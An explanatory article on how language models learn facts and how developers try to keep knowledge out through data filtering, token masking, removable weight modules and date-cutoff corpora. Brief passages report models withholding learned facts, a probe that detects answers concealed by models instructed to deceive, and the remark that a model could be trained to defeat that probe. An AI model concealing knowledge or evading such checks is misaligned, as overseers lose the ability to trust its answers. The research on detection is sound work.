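# Knowledge gaps from filtered training data, and how retrieval and fine-tuning fill them

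## How a language model comes to know an event

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers build it by fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to a body of text called the corpus. Anything the finished model can state about the world comes from those weights or from text it is given as input. Developers can therefore try to keep a model from learning about an event by leaving that event out of the corpus. If this works, the model has a knowledge gap, which is a fact missing from the weights because the corpus lacked the text that would have taught it.

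Suppose a corpus stops at the end of 1930, and a user asks a model trained on it who was president of the United States in 1936. The corpus may hold plenty about Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but he first won the presidency in November 1932, so no document in it should give the answer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a real model of this kind, talkie, which named Roosevelt anyway because the filter had missed some later text.

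### What training does to the weights

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the model over the corpus, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Facts enter the model through these adjustments because they improve its predictions. For example, weights that favor "Roosevelt" after "the 1936 election returned President" do better on a modern corpus than weights that don't.

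The penalty for a prediction is its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Researchers also convert probabilities to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into about 2.2. Log odds have no upper limit, so they show differences between probabilities near 1 more clearly. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 2.4 to the log odds, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9.

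### Three points of entry

Pretraining is the main point at which a fact can enter, but not the only one. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant and shape what it will and will not say. These stages are mostly about manners, but they use text too, and text carries facts. Levine and colleagues avoided the usual ready-made collections of instructions and replies for this reason, and built their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and other books of the right age. (They still used one current model to judge talkie's replies and another to converse with it, and they concede that such feedback makes its behavior somewhat anachronistic.)

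A model can also get information about an event at the time it answers a question. A user can paste a 1936 newspaper into the prompt, or software can search for one and add it automatically, which is called retrieval. The model can then give the answer with no change to its weights. Knowledge supplied in the prompt is called in-context knowledge, while parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone.

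In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured how well the same models answer questions from their training and from a passage in the prompt. They used nanochat, a family of small models with a fully public pretraining corpus, and sorted standard quiz questions by whether they could find a document in the corpus that contained the answer. On questions from Google searches with answers in the corpus, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters got 19.6% right from the question alone and 46.8% when the prompt also included a short passage containing the answer. Without a passage, it got 0.8% right on questions with no answer in the corpus.

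The last figure is roughly what to expect when the answer is entirely absent from the training data. The 19.6% is stranger because the answer was in the corpus and the model still failed most of the time.

### How many documents it takes

One document is rarely enough for a language model to learn a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. The 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Questions with few documents don't seem to be harder in themselves, since human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions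 with the fewest.

The same researchers also ran what amounts to a filtering experiment. They deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the original model could not answer those either.

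Their counts are rough, because only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough to answer the question, so "ten documents" may mean three or four that state the fact. Still, it matters that the two names appear together. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a pair co-occurred fewer than five times, the number of documents naming only one of the two did not predict accuracy. On this evidence, a thousand articles about Governor Roosevelt would do little to help a model answer the question about 1936.

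In nanochat, Gu and colleagues found the same slope: accuracy more than doubled between questions with one to five answering documents and questions with more than fifty. Their smallest models, at 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and got almost everything wrong. Size and frequency evidently work together, and Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a single curve to the two:

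$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on a topic (a stand-in for how often the training text covers it), and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The logistic function σ converts log odds into a number between 0 and 1, so it maps 2.2 to 0.9. Each tenfold increase in coverage adds a fixed amount to the log odds of good recall, and each tenfold increase in model size adds its own fixed amount. Smith and colleagues asked models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked how much of each reference was real. Across 16 models, the curve accounts for 60% of the variation. *S* is a rough measure, since a topic with more papers also has more separate facts to remember. If the S-shape holds, deleting 90% of the documents on a topic affects recall most in the middle of the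 curve, and much less when the model recalls the topic almost perfectly or hardly at all.

Invented facts give tighter control, because no document outside the experiment contains them. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, wrote 2,048 of them (one concerns Cultramive, a company selling silver-plated bicycles) and mixed paraphrases into the pretraining data at chosen rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was around chance with no insertions and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, seeing a fact in one language helped the model answer questions in the other only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. So if foreign newspapers were left in the corpus, a small model might learn very little from them that it could use to answer questions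 in English. At 7 billion parameters the figure was 5.9%, so this may not hold for large models.

The size of the corpus also matters. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with text inserted to measure how the larger corpus dilutes it. One would expect dilution if training on other text makes a model forget a fact.

### One passage, one exposure

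In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tracked this process for a single passage. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each training step updated the weights on a batch of 256 rows of text. In 24 of the runs, they replaced one row at step 200 of 9,536 with a row containing a 194-token passage. Eight of these runs got a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr on the Beatles' 1964 tour, eight got a matching account of Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist, and eight got random characters. The remaining eight runs had no insertion. Runs with the same random seed were bit-for-bit identical until the swap, so any later difference between them must have come from the contents of that row.

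Fifty steps later, models that had trained on one of the two biographies predicted it better than models that had trained on the other. This advantage appeared in all eight seeds and was 0.039 nats for the invented passage and 0.044 for the true one, or roughly 4% more probability on each token. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it for either passage. The evidence that it disappeared is stronger for Harrington, where the experiment could have detected a difference of 0.025 nats. For Nicol the threshold was 0.079 nats, so an advantage as large as the original could have remained undetected.

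The weights did not return to where they would have been without the alteration. At the end of training, the distance between an altered run and an otherwise identical unaltered run was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. But random characters moved the weights just as far as the biographies did, so this distance does not show that the model retained the passage.

For a developer worried about one stray document, this is mildly reassuring, but the result comes from one model size, one pair of biographies and one insertion point, about 2% of the way through training. The effect of a document that appears in the last few hundred steps has far less time to fade. Repetition also matters. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes a 2024 experiment with invented facts as showing that knowledge builds up through many small updates, each of which decays unless the fact is repeated.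 *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps and likewise found that it gained and lost facts during pretraining, with frequent facts faring better.

### Four kinds of apparent ignorance

If the model with the 1930 cutoff answers "Herbert Hoover," the error could have more than one cause. The most obvious is that its corpus contained nothing about 1936.

| State | What happened | What gives it away |
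|---|---|---|
| Learned but not recalled | The weights hold the fact, but the question fails to bring it out | The answer appears in its original context, in a multiple-choice list, or after step-by-step reasoning |
| Learned but withheld | Post-training discouraged the model from stating it | The answer appears when a prompt sidesteps the assistant format, or in the model's internal activity |
| Learned, later unlearned | A developer trained the model further to remove it | The model relearns it unusually fast, and rates the right answer as oddly improbable |
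| Never learned | The corpus lacked the fact, or stated it too seldom | None of the above; the model relearns at the pace of one that never saw the fact |

Failed recall is common even in the strongest models profiled this way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but when asked without the passage and without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. When models built for such reasoning could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had missed, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. An answer that appears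 only after reasoning is thus weaker evidence of storage than a completed passage, since the model may have worked it out.

This changes how one should read the older work on rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, against 84.6% from the most visited. A filter that removes some but not all of the text on a subject could therefore cause a large model to answer plain questions wrongly while most of the facts stay in its weights. Multiple-choice questions will often reveal those facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that recall and recognition of a fact emerge at different points in training, which is another reason to run both kinds of test.

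The Chinese Qwen3 models are a well-documented natural case of models withholding facts they have learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested them on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, which they could hardly do if they had not learned the facts. They gave more truthful answers when they continued plain text outside the chat format or were shown honest answers to unrelated questions. No technique removed the falsehoods entirely, so a failed attempt to elicit a fact is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

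The method in Dingeto (2026), *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, presents a question with candidate answers and reads the model's internal activations to find which candidate stands out in the way correct answers usually do. In eight models instructed to deceive, it identified the concealed answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% on questions the models could not answer and 25% by chance. After unlearning, the signal dropped to the level of the questions the models could not answer. The method therefore distinguishes withheld knowledge from unlearned knowledge, but not unlearned knowledge from knowledge the model never had. Dingeto also warns that a developer could train a model to defeat it.

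In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built models with known histories. Two small models learned the birth cities of invented people. Some copies then unlearned 48 of these people while their lower layers stayed frozen, which guaranteed that the facts were still in the model. Other copies never saw those 48 people at all. Kaleem could not tell the two groups apart by asking questions (the score was 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance). Kaleem next applied standard unlearning methods to the whole network. Classifiers reading the internal activations then found no more trace of the facts than in a never-taught model, which agrees with Dingeto's result. But when Kaleem retrained these models on half of the forgotten people, their accuracy on the other half rose much more than a never-taught model's did, so finding no trace of a fact in the activations does not prove that it was removed.

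The probabilities also distinguished the unlearned models from one that had never been taught the facts. A never-taught GPT-2 assigned the correct birth city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, while two unlearned versions assigned it −33 and −36. A lack of training on a person would not explain such a low probability for that person's real birthplace. Part of the drop was general damage, since the unlearned models also assigned lower probabilities to cities for people they had never been taught about, but the drop was larger for the forgotten people.

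Both of Kaleem's tests require a comparison model trained the same way but without the fact. For a large model, that means paying for a second pretraining run. But the developer of the 1930 model has the corpus, which an outside auditor usually lacks, and can search it for any document that describes Roosevelt as president.

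## How a subject is filtered out of training data

To keep a model from learning about a subject, a developer has to find the training documents that cover it. A modern corpus is too large for people to read. The main corpus used in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) held about 410 million documents. Developers therefore use software filters, which miss some unwanted documents and flag some harmless ones. A filter's recall is the share of unwanted documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are unwanted.

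*Deep Ignorance* is a good example because it is unusually well documented. For the paper, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They tried to prevent some of these models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The steps of a filter

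The researchers defined their target by example because software can't apply a phrase like "biology relevant to weapons." They started with 24,453 scientific papers that specialists had collected for WMDP, a set of test questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They used another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what the filter should keep. To filter out the 1936 election, the two collections might be articles about that election and articles about other elections.

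The researchers next built a blocklist. They prompted a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then kept the 6,178 terms that were reasonably specific to the target. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of these terms. Looking up words takes very little compute, and it immediately cleared about 92% of the main corpus. On a labeled test set, the blocklist had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged there was harmless.

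Flagged documents can then go to a classifier, here a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a document belongs to the target subject. The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* gives three example sentences. One begins to describe the steps for creating a pathogen, and the filter removes it because it contains a blocked term and the classifier gives it a high probability. Another advises people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, and the filter keeps it because the classifier gives it a low probability. The third, about Albert Camus, contains no blocked terms, so it never reaches the classifier.

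Almost all the target examples were scientific papers, which is a problem if the same facts also appear on the web in other forms. The researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web documents that another model had labeled. They trained the classifier on about 198,000 documents.

Developers must also choose the probability at which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues chose a low threshold of 0.0105, which trades precision for recall. The filter removed any document that the classifier gave at least a 1.05% chance of belonging to the target. That was about 5% of the text for the last stage of pretraining, which contains more scientific and other specialized material. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

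The last step is to replace the removed text, because otherwise the filtered model trains on less text and any weakness might come from that. O'Brien and colleagues replaced it with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. They also trained the filtered models on slightly more than one full pass of their corpus to match the number of training tokens. The most elaborate version of the whole procedure added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model.

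*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways of scoring documents to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely names from a list appeared in a document. Another used two language models, one of them specialized in harmful text, and flagged documents that the specialized model predicted much better than the ordinary one.

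Chen and colleagues' best classifier on a labeled test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, prompted with a written description of the target. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check after the small one. But a model trained on the twice-checked corpus scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained with no filter, the opposite of the intended effect. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in their test. If so, a filter's test score may be a poor guide to its recall on the corpus.

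### What a filter leaves behind

Even a very good filter leaves something, and the amount follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a corpus has *N* documents, a share *p* of them contain the unwanted matter, and the filter has recall *r*. If it removes no harmless documents, it leaves (1 − *p*)*N* harmless ones and *p*(1 − *r*)*N* unwanted ones. The developer then tops the corpus back up to *N* with documents from the same source, after running them through the same filter. The new documents have the same mix as the ones that survived, so the unwanted share of the corpus is now

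$$\frac{p(1-r)}{(1-p)+p(1-r)}$$

Dividing this by the original share *p* gives the residual share, which is how dense the unwanted matter still is relative to the unfiltered corpus:

$$\text{residual share} = \frac{1-r}{(1-p)+p(1-r)}$$

If an event appears in one document in a thousand (*p* = 0.001), a filter with 99% recall removes 99% of the documents that mention it. This barely changes the size of the corpus, so the event's density falls to about 1% of its original value. In a corpus of a billion documents, a million would mention the event before filtering and about 10,000 would afterward.

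In a collection of wartime newspapers where 94% of documents touch on the war, the same filter leaves 0.01/(0.06 + 0.0094), or about 14% of the original density. It catches the same proportion of unwanted documents as before, but it discards 93% of the collection, and the replacements include more war documents that it misses. The developer would have to screen about 14 documents for each one kept.

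Wrongly removing harmless documents barely changes this calculation. If the filter also discarded 8% of them, the rare event's residual share would rise from 1.0% to about 1.1%. The harm from such mistakes is that the model loses other knowledge.

How much a model still knows about a filtered subject depends on how many mentions survive, so a residual share of 1% does not mean that it keeps 1% of its knowledge. If a famous event had a million mentions, 10,000 would survive, which might be plenty, judging by Kandpal and colleagues' results for BLOOM. The same filter would leave only ten mentions of an event that started with a thousand, which is usually too few.

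The formula also assumes that the documents the filter misses are typical, which they probably are not. A blocklist that requires two terms will pass a page that mentions the subject once, and a classifier trained mainly on scientific papers may miss a joke or a forum post. A model may therefore learn less from each missed document than it would have from each one the filter caught, but the recall figure alone can't show whether this is so.

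### What the filtered models know

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on the biology part of WMDP, with no documents in the prompt. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. In a harder version, the model never sees the options together. It assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the one with the highest probability after a correction for length counts as its choice.

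The researchers' strong and weak filters both used only the blocklist on the main corpus. They differed in the last stage of pretraining, where the weak filter added the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

| Filter | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Options scored separately | General exam (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
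| Strong: blocklist alone throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak: classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models performed at or near chance when the options were scored separately. On multiple choice, they stayed 9 to 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so the filters removed roughly half of its advantage over guessing. The differences among the filters are too small to rank them, since sampling error on 868 questions is about 1.6 points.

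The gap in test scores between the filtered and unfiltered models is better explained by missing biology knowledge than by unfamiliarity with the test format. Because the filter might also have removed practice questions, the researchers trained one model of each kind further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points, and the gap remained.

However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the same 868 questions. The results therefore show that a filter can remove a modest amount of knowledge, but not how much it would remove from a stronger model.

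Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model had even less harmful knowledge to remove, scoring 33.7% on harmful questions, where chance is again 25%. Their filtered model scored 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The margin of error on each score was 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real, but it is only 2.9 points. They found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code. The post gives the model's size only as "medium."

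Both studies filtered factual knowledge. Filtering for attitudes or style seems to work less well, and O'Brien and colleagues point to models that became easier to manipulate in some ways after developers removed toxic text. They suggest that filtering works when the unwanted material is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. Knowledge of an event is precise but much narrower than biology, so neither generalization settles how well filtering would remove it.

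### Dropping tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence in it matters. This is a serious limitation because models can learn from fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2 learned basic French from quotations in a few of its English training documents. A document filter aggressive enough to catch every such quotation would also discard a lot of English text.

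Rathi and Radford instead keep the document and leave the unwanted tokens out of training. They tried two versions. In *loss masking*, the model reads the unwanted tokens as context for later words but isn't trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This withholds more than masking does but makes the surrounding text less coherent.

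Either version requires a label for every token, and people don't normally label text that way. The researchers obtained labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They found 600 features that responded to medical matters and marked a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the marks to neighboring tokens, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count as medical, not just "catheter." Labeling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers.

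Researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They mainly measured the drop in compute efficiency, by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest model with token removal, the estimate was about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it. Filtering whole documents reduced efficiency by a factor of only about 30. The 7,000 figure calls for some caution because the models span only about two orders of magnitude in computation, so it seems to depend on extending a fitted line below the smallest model.

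Exam results support the main finding. After training on question formats, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering caused no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. The token-filtered models usually gave wrong or incoherent answers to open questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria."

The classifier still disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing a token helped. With enough scale, a model can lose a lot of harmless text and still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, though the lower threshold made performance somewhat worse in all areas.

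Researchers disagree about whether filtering remains effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise reports that filtering scales favorably. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger models will require more accurate classifiers because they learn more from each example. It cites evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

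These positions are compatible because a filter can become more effective relative to unfiltered training as models grow, even while the filtered models learn more about the subject. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly with scale than unfiltered models did. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses.

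### Steering the knowledge into removable weights

Shilov and colleagues assume that labeling will always miss some unwanted text. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), trains the model on all the text but is meant to confine what the model learns about the unwanted subject to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes afterward.

Training normally computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change to improve the last prediction. SGTM changes this process according to each text's label. If the text is clearly about the unwanted subject, the program sets the gradient to zero for all but the reserved weights, so only those change. If the text is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off while the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network learns to predict without them. Text with an uncertain label gets ordinary training.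 After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method should work better than a filter on text that is hard to classify. Once the reserved weights have become good at biology, for example, an unlabeled biology article will tend to change those weights more than the others, even though no rule forces it to. Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and found that unlabeled Spanish text did mostly change the reserved weights.

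They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights they kept. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked through. With a filter, all the text it misses leaks through. Leakage fell as the models grew, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

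A more realistic comparison used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, according to Wikipedia's topic classifier. A *weak* filter removed only the biology articles, while a *strict* filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, many of which contain some biology. Despite their names, these are not the filters from *Deep Ignorance*. SGTM reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer.

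At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, which was the aim. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it ended up better than the strictly filtered model, whose filter had removed those subjects, and worse than the weakly filtered one. It needed about 5 or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured performance by how well the models predicted text, because models this small do too poorly on exams for the scores to be informative.

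A successor called GRAM adds a removable module for each of several subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes tests with four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Because each module can be on or off, one training run produced 16 possible models. This could save a developer the cost of training one model for the public and another for, say, a vaccine laboratory. GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and says it may never do so.

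*DETER* (2026) adds to filtering in a different way, by training the model against the flagged text as well as leaving it out. This makes false alarms more harmful, because the model may be trained against harmless documents that filtering alone would only have removed. The model still learns the subject from documents that the classifier misses.

### The cost to nearby knowledge

Dangerous and useful knowledge often appear in the same documents, so filtering out the first may also remove some of the second. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine," "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics," which are common terms in medical literature. The problem may be worse in other fields. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and treats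 it as an open question whether filtering can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge there.

The experiments do find that filtering harms other knowledge, mostly in subjects close to the target. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, the main harm was to ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores on biology, the subject they were trying to preserve. On Wikipedia, even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment.

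A developer can replace the text a filter removes with general text on the same field. *Deep Ignorance* did this with its weak filter in the last stage of pretraining, and the model scored 44.8% on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, practically the same as without a filter. The strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points. The blocklist alone removed 8 to 9% of documents, and EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* describes the researchers' surprise at how little this affected unrelated knowledge.

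This is decent evidence that the damage is manageable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacement. The weak filter also removed only about half as many documents in the last stage as the strong one, which could explain some or all of the difference. MMLU is also fairly insensitive to this kind of damage because it tests what a student might know, so a virologist could lose a great deal of useful help without the score changing.

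Replacement also can't help where the same facts are both useful and dangerous, since any text that restores the useful knowledge restores the dangerous knowledge too. Anthropic's researchers concede that, for both filtering and GRAM, some knowledge may be too entangled with the rest for any method to separate cleanly.

### Which developers filter their released models

Several large developers say they filter their training data but give few details. OpenAI says in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training," with a focus on hazardous biosecurity knowledge, as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues also cite Google's technical report on Gemma 3, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and a statement from Meta. According to them, none of these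 documents specifies what the developer removed, how much, by what method, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their filtering.

"Filtering" does not always mean removing a subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that what the model's developers removed or redacted included duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and it leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A model trained with that kind of filter might know as much about any particular event as one trained without it.

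Developers of biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, have been more specific. The developers of two open models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left out viral data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly worse on other proteins. The gap in Evo 2 is less certain because, without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody knows how much knowledge the filter removed. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of such models.

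## Models trained only on text from before a date

Filtering by subject requires software that can recognize the subject, and such filters always miss something. Filtering by date looks much easier, though developers have to find out when each part of a text was written. A document finished in 1930 can't report an election held in 1936, whatever its topic, so keeping only documents from before a cutoff should remove all accounts of later events. This makes a date cutoff the most direct test of whether developers can keep a model ignorant of events. It is also an easy version of the test, because the model has no later text from which to work out what happened.

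### Building talkie and TypewriterLM

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The corpus contains books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are now in the public domain in the United States. To catch later material with a wrong date, they built a classifier that rejects whole documents based on anachronistic short sequences of words.

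They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered only halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. If so, talkie lacks a good deal of knowledge besides that of events after 1930.

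Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. It has 7.24 billion parameters and a training corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, the year before the First World War began. Almost 98% of the corpus comes from scanned books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and London court proceedings. Because the corpus is small, the researchers trained the model on it about 2.6 times over. They also built the list of tokens from the corpus, since a standard list would contain modern words.

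Turning TypewriterLM into an assistant required example questions and answers free of modern influence. Every word and number in an answer had to appear in a single source passage from before 1914, except for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this." For example, an answer drawn from a passage on steam engines could use the word "efficiency" only if the passage did. A program discarded answers that broke this rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

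Luo and colleagues made two training sets this way. For the first, with 1,000 examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. For the second, with 287,860 examples, the researchers trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write a question for any given answer. The rule applies only to the answers, and a modern model helped select the examples in both sets. But the rule is much stricter than asking a modern model to write in an old style, which could let in many later ideas.

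### Yearly models for economists

Economic historians have built a family of such models called Ranke-4B. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models of pre-1918 Polish, describes Ranke-4B as a set of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers can use such a series to compare models trained with and without text about a particular war or depression.

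Other economists want models with recent cutoffs, one for each year, because they test forecasting methods on past data. Suppose a researcher asks a model to read company news from 2015 and predict which shares will rise. A model trained on text up to 2024 may have learned which companies did well. This problem, called lookahead bias, makes the method look better than it would have been in 2015.

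To avoid it, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, built ChronoGPT, a series of models with 1.5 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first one on 7 billion tokens, passing over them about ten times, and then continued training on newer text to produce the later ones. A second series, DatedGPT, has twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters and yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, according to Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*

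The two projects give different impressions of how much lookahead bias matters. He and colleagues used their models to pick shares from the news, earned risk-adjusted returns similar to those from a much larger Llama model with no date limit, and concluded that the bias is modest. But Arunkumar and colleagues report that DatedGPT's developers found an advantage for models whose training covered the outcomes, worth 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) of return per standard deviation.

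These models are weaker than ordinary ones, partly because they are small. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a series of yearly models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Their 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma 3 4B, an ordinary model of about the same size. They argue that removing lookahead bias reduces performance very little, which seems optimistic given the 11-point gap to Gemma. Their source has an advantage over a library, because a web page saved in 2013 can't contain anything written later.

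### How later text gets in

Dating old books is harder, as Liu (2026) found in *Lüshi-1840* when building a model of Chinese from before 1840. The available collections give no publication dates, so Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained little text from 1644 to 1840, but thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after 1840.

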